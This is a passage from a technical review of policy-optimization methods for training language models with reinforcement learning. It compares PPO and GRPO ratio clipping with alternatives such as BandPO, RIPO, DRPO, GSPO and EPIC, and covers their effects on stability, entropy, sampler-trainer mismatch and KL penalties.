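| 7B base | 55.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 0.2 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 20.6 |
| 7B instruct | 75.6 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

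Çağatan and colleagues say that GRPO collapsed at eight passes for every base model except the largest, which collapsed at 16. By the stricter test of losing more than half of the lead over a useless policy, only the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had collapsed at eight passes. The other small models had lost roughly a third of their accuracy. At 16 passes, every GRPO model had collapsed.

The largest model's resistance may be due to its lower learning rate rather than its size. The smaller models used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the 7-billion-parameter models used 10⁻⁶. GRPO was stable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of passes was 8 × 10⁻⁶ or 12 × 10⁻⁶, and it failed at 16 × 10⁻⁶ and 24 × 10⁻⁶. This fits the convergence analysis by Döring and colleagues, in which doubling the number of updates requires roughly halving the learning rate. Running the largest model at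 the higher learning rate would show whether size also matters.

The quadratic penalty extended the stable range but still failed in some cases. At 16 passes, the 7-billion-parameter base model fell to 20.6% on MATH-500 and 5.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smallest base model fell to 2% on GSM8K, although it kept 38% on MATH-500. One possible cause, which Çağatan and colleagues did not test, is how strongly the penalty pulls on extreme ratios. For a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10, the penalty makes the gradient 46 times as large as under PPO. The gradient points in the right direction, but a few such tokens could dominate an update.

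Stability also depends on how the trainer reuses the data. In 32 further runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, Çağatan and colleagues varied the number of mini-batches as well as the number of passes. Making eight passes caused a collapse, but splitting a batch into as many as eight mini-batches, each used once, did not. Four passes were stable on their own but could fail when combined with more mini-batches.

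Zhang and colleagues saw no collapse with clipped GRPO at eight or 16 updates per batch, possibly because their trainer split each batch into separate mini-batches and used every rollout once. But the final reward was lower at 16 updates (0.66) than at eight (0.72).

Performance can degrade even when each rollout is used only once. Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with clipped GRPO and increased the number of updates per batch from one to eight to 32, without repeating any rollouts. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell modestly, from 87.9% to 86.1% and then 82.4%, but the score on a coding benchmark fell much further, from 0.67 to 0.38 and then 0.24.

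### The quadratic penalty with a learned reward

Çağatan and colleagues also tested the penalty in RLHF, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a learned reward. Their baseline, which they call RLOO, used RLOO advantages in PPO's clipped objective. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷. Based on the batch sizes, they made either eight or 16 updates per batch, depending on whether the rollout batch counts responses or prompts. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001 in the main runs.

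The policy did not collapse with either clipping or the quadratic penalty. With clipping, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while responses kept getting longer. With the quadratic penalty, the reward rose more slowly and response length stayed stable.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Clipping | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
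| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's responses with those of another model. Clipping and the quadratic penalty have similar raw win rates, but most of the clipped model's gain disappears once the comparison adjusts for length. The clipped model also lost 12% of its average score on the general benchmarks, while the model trained with the quadratic penalty lost 4%. The largest losses were in commonsense reasoning, but both models improved at school mathematics.

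These results are evidence of reward overoptimization and lost abilities, not of policy collapse. They don't show that clipping caused the losses, since there was no run without any limit on the ratios. The quadratic penalty may have helped only by slowing training. It would have been fairer to compare the final model from the penalty run with an earlier checkpoint from the clipped run that had the same learned reward.

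### How far the policy moves within a batch

| Study | Model and reward | Updates per batch | Clipping activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama, 7B; learned reward | 2 | Under 5% of the loss | Removing clipping did no harm |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B; checked answers and format | Probably 8 | About 1% of ratios | GRPO collapsed with and without clipping. Without the ratio as a multiplier, training was stable, but responses became trivial unless clipping was on |
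| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B; checked answers | 2 | Not given for GRPO | Removing clipping destabilized GRPO but not Dr. GRPO |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B; checked answers | 1 | None | GRPO collapsed within 800 steps |
| Çağatan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B; checked answers | 2 to 16, repeating the same rollouts | Rose with reuse | Clipped GRPO failed at 8 or 16 |
| Çağatan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B; learned reward | 8 or 16 | Rose during training | No collapse, but the clipped model lost more abilities |

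These results would be consistent with each other if clipping mattered only when the policy moves far within a batch. When the policy barely moves, the ratios stay close to 1, so the multiplier and the clipping have little effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this for GRPO in the limit of small steps. If the learning rate is far below the clip range, neither the multiplier nor the clipping changes the main term in the average direction of learning.

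How much clipping matters should depend on the learning rate, how often each batch is reused, the starting model and the scale of the advantages. The evidence is strongest for reuse, since more passes over the same batch damaged every GRPO model that Çağatan and colleagues tested. There is also evidence for the learning rate. It seems to explain which of their models failed first, and *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the standard ε = 0.2 did not prevent collapse under aggressive settings.

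The starting model has some effect. With the quadratic penalty at 16 passes, none of the instruct models collapsed, while two of the three base models collapsed on at least one mathematics benchmark. But a strong starting point can't explain the opposite results at two updates per batch, because Zhang and colleagues also started from a pretrained model that could follow instructions, and removing clipping still destabilized it.

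The scale of the advantages might help explain that case, as might the KL penalty, which Ahmadian and colleagues used and Zhang and colleagues did not. The two experiments also differ in model, task, reward and algorithm, so we cannot tell which difference was decisive. Jin and colleagues' run without clipping was stable even though it used the same normalization as the unstable Countdown run, which makes the advantage scale a less convincing explanation.

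A more direct measurement also counts against the explanation. In their 3-billion-parameter runs, Çağatan and colleagues found similar KL divergence between successive policies for GRPO and the quadratic penalty, although GRPO was less stable. They concluded that large shifts between policies did not explain the difference in stability. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because an average can hide a few tokens that moved very far. But if distance does matter, it must be the distance at particular tokens, which these experiments did not measure.

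### Collapse with a single update per batch

When Zhang and colleagues trained GRPO fully on-policy on Countdown, the reward first improved and then collapsed within 800 steps, and the policy drifted far from the reference policy. A small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on-policy also deteriorated sharply late in training. These results are the hardest to explain. If clipping works by limiting how far the policy moves within a batch, its absence shouldn't matter in fully on-policy training, where there is no such movement.

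Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to inactive clipping, but that alone does not explain why training with two updates per batch was stable. The first of the two updates is also unclipped and uses the same learning rate, so clipping can affect only the second. If clipping made the difference, removing the gradients of some tokens in every other update was enough to prevent a collapse that built up over hundreds of batches. Clipping may have kept the probabilities of a few fast-rising tokens from rising further in each batch.

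Batch size is also a confounding factor, because the fully on-policy runs averaged each gradient over 128 prompts instead of 64. Averaging over more prompts reduces noise, and Adam takes larger steps when gradients are less noisy, so the fully on-policy updates may have been larger.

Other evidence suggests that fully on-policy training is usually among the safer choices. Xie and colleagues got the best results from GRPO with one update per batch, on both mathematics and code, and the Tülu 3 team switched to a single update to keep its largest model stable. The collapses that Zhang and colleagues saw may therefore depend on their models, tasks or batch sizes. Or their data may not have been perfectly on-policy, because the rollout software can assign tokens slightly different probabilities than the training software does.

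The proposed remedy, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), averages the log-probability of a response's tokens under the current policy and ignores the response if the average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86. For example, it ignores a response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 (an average of −0.11) but keeps one whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8 (an average of −0.22). LGPO does not use an importance ratio.

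LGPO remained stable in the fully on-policy runs where GRPO collapsed. In ordinary training it performed about as well as GRPO, averaging 26.0 on four mathematics benchmarks with one model, compared with GRPO's 25.5, and 34.0 with another, compared with 33.0. One pass through the data took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 with GRPO, because the LGPO trainer did not have to compute probabilities under the old policy.

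Several tests suggest that it matters which responses are dropped, not just how many. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps. It also collapsed when they dropped only the confident responses with positive advantages, or when they let a small fraction of confident responses through. A threshold closer to zero led to an early collapse, while a stricter one slowed learning and the run eventually became unstable. The method depends on a well-chosen threshold, although the same value worked for both models and both tasks.

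LGPO ignored 24.7% of training tokens on Countdown. About half of those had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing anyway, and most of the rest had negative advantages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that punishing a confident but wrong response also punishes the many correct steps in it, which could gradually erode skills the model already has. This would explain how a policy can collapse without moving far within a batch. It would also mean LGPO works differently from a trust region, since it selects which responses to learn from without measuring how far the policy has moved.

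### Why a low clip fraction can be misleading

Ahmadian and colleagues took their low clip fraction as a sign that the policy was changing slowly, and removing clipping confirmed that it was unnecessary in their runs. Liu and colleagues found an even lower clip fraction, about 1%, in a setting where clipping made a large difference, so clip fraction alone doesn't show whether clipping is needed.

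The clip fraction is an average over updates with very different amounts of clipping. The first update on a batch normally has none, so with two updates per batch, an average of 5% means 10% on the second.

The clipped tokens can also account for a larger share of the gradient than of the token count. A token with a probability of 0.99 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, and its gradient is tiny. Tokens that cross the upper limit start at lower probabilities and tend to have larger gradients. For example, if one token in a hundred has a gradient of size 0.9 and the other 99 average 0.1, that one token accounts for about 8% of the summed gradient sizes.

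Clipping also changes the policy that later batches start from, so it affects the clip fraction measured in those batches. A token whose ratio stops at 1.2 in each of ten successive batches becomes about six times as likely, while one whose ratio reaches 1.3 each time becomes about 14 times as likely. We therefore can't tell from the clip fraction in a run with clipping how far those tokens' probabilities would have moved without it.

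The clip fraction doesn't count bad tokens that have become much more likely, because PPO leaves their gradients active. Liu and colleagues consider these tokens the most dangerous, and a few of them can destabilize a run while the clip fraction stays close to zero.

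## Where ratio clipping fails: rare tokens, falling entropy and mismatched samplers

PPO uses the importance ratio to estimate how far the policy has moved, but the ratio for one sampled token is imprecise. The same ratio can correspond to a tiny change in the policy for a rare token and a large one for a common token. Clipping also raises or lowers the policy's entropy regardless of the reward. The ratio can be exactly 1 even though the rollouts came from a different distribution, because the software that generates them computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them.

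The experiments in this section used automatically checked answers or random rewards. How well their results apply to a learned reward depends on whether the mechanism behind each failure involves the reward.

### One ratio, very different changes

With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before PPO removes its gradient, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that clipping holds back rare tokens and lets common ones take over. The second rise is 80 times as large in absolute terms. If all the other tokens shrink in proportion, it also produces a KL divergence about a thousand times as large, 0.18 compared with 0.00018.

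However, these are the largest changes that clipping permits, and common tokens rarely reach them. A token's logit has to rise by 1.8 to take its probability from 0.8 to 0.96, but by only 0.18 to take it from 0.01 to 0.012. In practice, the upper limit therefore mostly restrains rare tokens.

Falling probabilities show the same bias. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token that drops from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside the clipping range, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. A token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, although it has gained less than 0.1% of the probability. The average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy is twice the total variation distance between the policies. PPO in effect estimates this average from one sampled token, which is very noisy when the vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens.

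Rare tokens also make up too much of a typical response to ignore. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.8% of tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a probability of 0.01 or less. At that rate, a 4,096-token response would contain about 320 of them.

### Setting each token's limit from a divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, work backwards from a trust region. For a token with old probability p, they ask how far its ratio ρ could go if the divergence over the whole vocabulary had to stay below δ. The cheapest way to move one token is to multiply all the others by the same factor, (1 − ρp) / (1 − p), which leaves ρ as the only unknown. With the KL divergence, the lower and upper limits are the two solutions of

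−p log ρ − (1 − p) log( (1 − ρp) / (1 − p) ) = δ

This equation has no closed-form solution for ρ, so the trainer solves it numerically for each token. Two other divergences have explicit formulas for the limits, 1 ± δ/p for total variation and 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p) for the chi-squared divergence. The rest of the clipped objective is unchanged.

Riemannian isometric policy optimization (RIPO), the method of Cai and colleagues, uses limits of 1 ± √(δ/p). They derive these limits from the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence, counting only the sampled token's own term. The formula matches BandPO's chi-squared formula except that it omits the factor 1 − p, which accounts for the other tokens. Omitting this factor barely changes the limits for a rare token, but widens them considerably for a common one.

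In divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), Qi and colleagues limit the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is equivalent to BandPO's total variation formula. The table gives the highest probability a token with a positive advantage can reach before each rule removes its gradient.

| Rule | Token starting at 0.01 | Token starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.96 |
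| DAPO, upper ε = 0.28 | 0.013 | No limit |
| RIPO, δ = 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.93 |
| RIPO, δ = 0.05 | 0.032 | No limit |
| BandPO with KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.90 |
| DPPO, δ = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

Both BandPO and RIPO improved on ordinary clipping in their creators' experiments. All runs used GRPO advantages, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and mathematics problems. The BandPO runs made four updates per batch and the RIPO runs made eight. Scores are average percentage accuracy over three benchmarks for BandPO and seven for RIPO, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

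| Method and model | Ordinary clipping | DAPO's range | New limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BandPO, Qwen 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| BandPO, Qwen 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| BandPO, Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| BandPO, Llama 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| RIPO, Qwen 1.7B | 11.2 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| RIPO, Llama 3B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| RIPO, Qwen 4B | 25.7 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| RIPO, Qwen 8B | 28.5 | 30.6 | 38.5 |

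Li, Wang and colleagues also checked that their limits work as intended. In the 3-billion-parameter runs, BandPO and ordinary clipping affected about the same share of tokens overall. But with ordinary clipping, about 20% of the clipped tokens had started below a probability of 0.2 and hit the upper limit, and this share was as high as 60% in the first 50 steps. BandPO cut it to almost zero. Entropy ended at 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with ordinary clipping. The clearest link to stability comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which collapsed around step 340 in every run with ordinary clipping.

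BandPO's lead over DAPO's range is less secure. On the 3-billion-parameter model, changing δ from 0.05 to 0.03 or 0.10 lowered the score to about 20.4 and 20.3 respectively, slightly below DAPO's 20.5. Loosening BandPO's limits for common tokens to match DAPO's lowered the average on all four models by 0.2 to 1.5 points, which suggests some of the benefit comes from the tighter limits on common tokens.

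RIPO's results don't fit that explanation. At its default δ of 0.05, its limits are wider than PPO's for every token, so it can't have gained from tighter ones. At δ = 0.02, where the limits are tighter than PPO's for tokens with a probability above 0.5, the largest model scored 40.8 on one benchmark, compared with 43.8 at the default and 31.7 with ordinary clipping. Most of RIPO's advantage therefore seems to come from wider limits on rare tokens.

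A later experiment by a team that included several of RIPO's creators found a much smaller benefit. On a 30-billion-parameter model, RIPO averaged 33.0 over four benchmarks, higher than GRPO's 28.7 but lower than DAPO's 35.5.

### Penalties, and good tokens that become rare

The quadratic penalty that Çağatan and colleagues tested has the same bias as clipping, because it depends on the squared change in the ratio. Yao and colleagues' divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO) multiplies that penalty by the token's old probability. This scales each token's gradient by 1 − |π − π_old|/δ if the update would move the token's probability further from its old value, and by 1 + |π − π_old|/δ if it would move the probability back.

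For a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10, the ratio-based penalty multiplies the gradient by 46. If that token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01, DRPO with δ = 0.15 multiplies the gradient by only 1.06, so one such token can no longer dominate an update.

In an ablation, DRPO worked about as well when its penalty applied only to tokens outside DPPO's limit. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from pulling back tokens that are already past the limit, which clipping never does. The reported δ of 12.5 makes this hard to judge, because it would keep the multiplier between 0.92 and 1.08, and the penalty would do almost nothing. The 12.5 may be the inverse of δ, which would make δ 0.08.

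Ordinary clipping can also fail to restore the probability of good tokens after it falls. In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, which alternate between reasoning and querying a search tool. The reward measured the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. With GRPO, the ratios stayed near 1 for a while and then dropped sharply towards zero. The reward rose at first but fell with the ratios, and the policy did not recover.

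The researchers think the problem comes from tokens in successful responses that had become unlikely under the current policy. PPO multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio, so these tokens get very little gradient. The researchers add 0.1 × log ρ to the objective for tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio ρ below 1. This term's gradient doesn't shrink with the ratio, so for a token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 0.01, the multiplier on ∇ log π rises from 0.01 to 0.11. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 44.2% exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 33.6% for the GRPO-based agent it built on.

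Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, propose clipping based on ρA, the product of the ratio and the advantage, because the advantage scales a token's gradient as much as the ratio does. They keep the gradient only while ρA lies between −α and α. Unlike ordinary clipping, this rule can act on the first update. The best accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.6 to 4.0 points higher than with PPO and 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than with GRPO. Like dual clipping, however, the rule stops correcting a bad token once that token has become much more likely.

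The bias against rare tokens follows from the arithmetic of clipping, so it exists with any reward. But all of these gains from removing it come from experiments with verifiable rewards. Cai and colleagues tested RIPO's limits in PPO with a critic, the closest of these setups to the usual RLHF algorithm. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 1.2 to 3.1 points across four model sizes, but a program still checked the answers. With a learned reward, letting the probabilities of rare tokens rise faster could also help the policy find responses that the reward model overrates.

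### How clipping changes entropy

The bias against rare tokens also affects entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) study the two clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The lower limit, *clip-low*, applies to tokens with a negative advantage, and the upper limit, *clip-high*, applies to tokens with a positive advantage.

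Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.112. If one of the rare tokens rises to 0.012 and the common token falls to 0.978, entropy rises to 0.121. If the rare token instead falls to 0.008 and the common token rises to 0.982, entropy falls to 0.103. The common token can never reach a ratio of 1.2, and its probability would have to fall to 0.784 to reach a ratio of 0.8, so the tokens that hit either limit are nearly always rare ones. Clip-high keeps entropy lower than it would otherwise be by stopping rare tokens from rising further, while clip-low keeps it higher by stopping them from falling further.

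Park and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that takes small steps and has a separate parameter for every token in every context. The proof also requires one token to have most of the probability, which is usually true of a pretrained model. In responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A model with random weights, whose predictions are almost uniform, showed no entropy bias from clipping.

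To separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward, the researchers first assigned rewards at random. Random rewards don't favour any token on average, so to a first approximation entropy should stay constant without clipping. But it fell with the standard ε of 0.2 on both sides. Clip-high had a stronger effect than clip-low, probably in part because the clipping range is uneven on a logarithmic scale. A rare token's logit has to rise by 0.18 for its ratio to reach 1.2, but fall by 0.22 for its ratio to reach 0.8. Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and clipping had the same effects when the loss included a KL penalty.

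A second test used real rewards and the AdamW optimizer. After one ordinary update, the researchers copied the model, the optimizer's running averages and the batch, then made the next update four times, with no clipping, clip-low only, clip-high only, and both. Clip-low raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and clip-high lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016. Everything else was identical, so this is strong evidence that clipping caused the difference. The changes are small, but they come from a single update.

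The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. In the table, pass@32 is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, and mean@32 is its average accuracy over those attempts.

| Clipping | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits, ε = 0.2 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| No clip-low | 50.2 | 35.6 |
| No clip-high | 58.5 | 38.2 |

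Without clip-high, the model solved more problems within 32 attempts but was no more accurate on a typical attempt. Its pass@32 was five points higher, a difference of nearly twice the standard deviation between runs. Most of the gain came from one competition, AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%.

Learning which answers are correct also lowers entropy, apart from any effect of clipping, because it concentrates the policy's probability. In a smaller model trained on real rewards, entropy fell even without clip-high, although removing clip-high raised entropy under random rewards.

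Clipping changes entropy even when the reward contains no information, so it should also change entropy with a learned reward. This effect depends on tokens reaching the clipping limits, so it should be weak in runs with little clipping, like those of Ahmadian and colleagues, and absent with a single update per batch.

### DAPO's higher limit

DAPO loosens the upper clipping limit by raising its ε from 0.2 to 0.28, and leaves the lower ε at 0.2. Cai and colleagues consider the change negligible for rare tokens, since a token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. That holds for one batch, but the difference compounds over successive batches. After ten, DAPO's limit lets a token become about 12 times as likely, compared with about 6 times under the old limit.

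The effect of DAPO's clipping range on entropy varies between experiments. In the 3-billion-parameter BandPO runs, it prevented the early fall in entropy and kept entropy at about the same level as BandPO. In the 8-billion-parameter RIPO experiments, ordinary clipping drove entropy close to zero, while DAPO's range let it grow uncontrollably.

Rising entropy can be more dangerous than falling entropy. When Cai and colleagues gave RIPO a much looser upper limit than lower limit, entropy exploded and the reward suddenly fell. These runs scored between 27.5 and 28.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 31.7 for ordinary clipping. The researchers attribute this to the uneven limits, which make probabilities much easier to raise than to lower. That can't be the whole explanation, because the runs without clip-high had no upper limit and still scored well. Those runs also started from a model that had already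 learned to follow instructions, and they did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

### Whether a policy has to spend entropy to gain reward

If falling entropy were simply the price of a higher reward, there would be little point in preventing it. Cui and colleagues made a case for this view in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They found that performance R and entropy H approximately follow

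R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. Going from an entropy of 1 to 0.5 gains 1.07a, and going from 0.5 to 0 gains another 0.65a. After that, the policy has no entropy left to trade for reward.

Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of upper and lower clipping limits. Models with higher entropy consistently had a higher pass@32, but entropy had no clear relation to mean@32. Similarly, in their 7-billion-parameter runs, removing the upper limit improved pass@32 without lowering mean@32. So a policy can keep more of its entropy without losing average accuracy.

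The two findings are compatible because the formula describes how performance and entropy change during training, while Park and colleagues compare models trained with different clip ranges. A different range could change the constants a and b, and therefore the ceiling.

Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee useful exploration. Cai and colleagues gave each trained 8-billion-parameter model 128 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. The model trained with DAPO's clipping range, whose entropy had grown the most, solved 40.0% of the problems at least once. The model trained with ordinary clipping solved 53.3%, although its entropy had fallen almost to zero. RIPO, with moderate entropy, solved 60.0%. Randomness helps only if it leads to different plausible solutions, and a policy that is too random mostly produces more mistakes.

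### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most systems generate rollouts with a separate inference engine built for speed. The training engine then recomputes the token probabilities with different low-level code and sometimes at a different numerical precision. Because their rounding errors differ, the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical. The rollouts are then slightly off-policy before the first training update.

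The correct importance ratio compares the current policy in the training engine with the old policy in the inference engine, where the token came from. It has two factors:

π_train / π_infer,old = (π_train / π_train,old) × (π_train,old / π_infer,old)

The first factor is the change due to training, and the second is the mismatch between the engines. Many trainers recompute the old probabilities in the training engine, so their ratio contains only the first factor and is exactly 1 on the first update, however large the mismatch.

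*Truncated importance sampling* puts the second factor back, with a cap. Each token's term in the objective is multiplied by

min( π_train,old / π_infer,old, C )

Suppose C is 2. A token with probability 0.02 in the inference engine and 0.01 in the training engine gets a weight of 0.5, because the sampler produces it twice as often as the training engine would. A token with probability 0.01 in the inference engine and 0.03 in the training engine would get a weight of 3, but the cap reduces it to 2. The cap introduces some bias but prevents any single token from dominating the batch. Yao and colleagues credit the technique to an August 2025 post by Feng Yao and others, *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. A related approach drops tokens or responses with extreme weights instead of capping the weights.

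Trainers can also use the inference engine's probabilities directly as the denominator of PPO's ratio. The ratio is then correct, but the mismatch alone can trigger clipping, and rare tokens are again the most affected. If the engines' logits for a very rare token differ by 0.25, the ratio is about 1.28, which is outside PPO's usual range before any training has happened. For a token with probability 0.99, the same difference gives a ratio of 1.002. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with identical parameters in both engines. The ratios fluctuated widely for rare tokens, while the absolute differences in probability were much steadier. A limit on the absolute change in probability, such as DPPO's, is therefore less sensitive to the mismatch.

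### Numerical precision

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. BF16, the usual choice for training language models, stores numbers with a relative error of up to about 0.4%. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but its limit is about 0.05% because it uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), by the DPPO team, proposed switching from BF16 to FP16 to shrink the mismatch at its source. But very small gradients can round to zero in FP16 unless the software scales them up first.

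FP8 is faster but has only 8 bits, and in a common version the relative error can exceed 6%. Yao and colleagues used it to stress-test several methods by training the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, once with FP8 only for the rollouts and once with FP8 throughout. GRPO with DAPO's higher upper limit and the ratio-based quadratic penalty both often collapsed before reaching reasonable accuracy. DRPO trained stably in both cases and matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six of the paper's experiments.

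Removing the trust region sometimes worked well, but accuracy dropped in three of the six experiments. In one of them, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 25% to 17%. The collapses at low precision therefore suggest that limiting the ratio is a poor way to enforce a trust region when the ratio is noisy, not that a trust region is unnecessary.

The mismatch between engines arises before the response is scored, so it also affects RLHF systems that sample with a separate engine. It is less certain how much damage it does with a learned reward, since in all of these collapses the reward came from checking answers. Reasoning models also write very long responses, so small errors add up over more tokens.

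### Mixture-of-experts models and sequence-level ratios

The mismatch is especially troublesome in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router network sends each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for instance, uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error or a small parameter update can change which one the router picks, and the token's probability can then jump.

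One remedy is *routing replay*, in which the system records which experts each token used and makes the trainer use the same ones. Another is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response. To keep that ratio from exploding with length, GSPO takes the geometric mean:

s = ( π(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens in the response y. Suppose a switch of experts doubles the probability of one token in a 1,000-token response. That token's own ratio is 2, far outside the clip range, but s rises only to 1.0007. On the other hand, once s leaves its range, GSPO can remove the gradients of the whole response, including tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed. The averaging also hides how far the policy has moved. If every token's ratio is 1.01, s is only 1.01, but the whole response has become about 21,000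 times as likely.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, report that developers are still divided. Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip individual tokens with GRPO. Their own method, exact-KL prefix clipping, is a compromise. At each position t, it computes the ratio r for everything written up to that point and requires

r − 1 − log r ≤ tδ / p̄

where p̄ is the geometric mean of the old probabilities of those tokens. Averaged over the old policy's responses, the left side is exactly the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the first t tokens. With the paper's upper δ of 0.002 and a p̄ of 0.9, the limit on r is about 1.8 after 100 tokens and 4.8 after 1,000. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, r is 2.7 after 100 tokens. EPIC clips at that point, while PPO sees 100 ratios well inside its range.

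The researchers compared these methods on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with eight updates per batch, checked answers and three runs each.

| Method | What it limits | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token ratio | 28.7 |
| GSPO | Response ratio | 32.8 |
| RIPO | Token ratio, by probability | 33.0 |
| DAPO | Token ratio, with a higher upper limit | 35.5 |
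| EPIC | Ratio up to each token | 39.3 |

GSPO and DAPO both beat GRPO, DAPO by the larger margin, so mixture-of-experts models don't always need a sequence-level ratio. In a separate comparison, routing replay raised the score of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit from 34.0 to 36.8 or 36.4, depending on the version of replay. EPIC, which uses no replay, scored 38.1 and needed 77.5% and 93.0% less memory than the two replay versions in the program that coordinates training.

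These scores are better evidence about peak accuracy than about stability. The researchers scored each run at its best checkpoint, which they selected on the same four benchmarks, so a run that peaked early and then collapsed could still rank highly.

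## KL penalties and the other safeguards

Clipping and its replacements all measure how far the policy has moved from the old policy, which the trainer replaces with every batch, so they don't limit how far the policy moves over a whole run. The KL penalty does, because it measures the distance from a fixed reference policy.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.01, and every batch multiplies that probability by 1.2, the upper limit of PPO's usual clip range. The probabilities of the other tokens shrink in proportion.

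| Batches | Token's probability | KL from the old policy | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.0010 | 0.062 |
| 15 | 0.154 | 0.0028 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.383 | 0.0091 | 1.11 |

No single batch moves the policy by a KL of more than 0.01, and the 20 steps sum to 0.044. The total divergence is 25 times that sum, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance. A token that starts at a probability of one in a million could reach 0.87 in 75 batches without leaving the clip range, and the Llama 2 run in the first section lasted about 78 batches. In practice, tokens rarely reach the limit in every batch, and steps in random directions partly cancel. But if the reward model consistently overrates one kind of response, the updates push the policy in the same direction in every batch.

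A KL penalty can also use the old policy as its anchor, and then it allows the same accumulation. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes a method of this kind for systems whose rollouts come from outdated versions of the policy. For any anchor, the policy that best balances the reward R against the penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π_anchor(y) exp( R(y) / β )

If a trainer found this optimum exactly and then made it the new anchor, each round would multiply the policy by another factor of exp(R/β). A hundred rounds with β = 1 would produce the same policy as one round anchored at the reference with β = 0.01.

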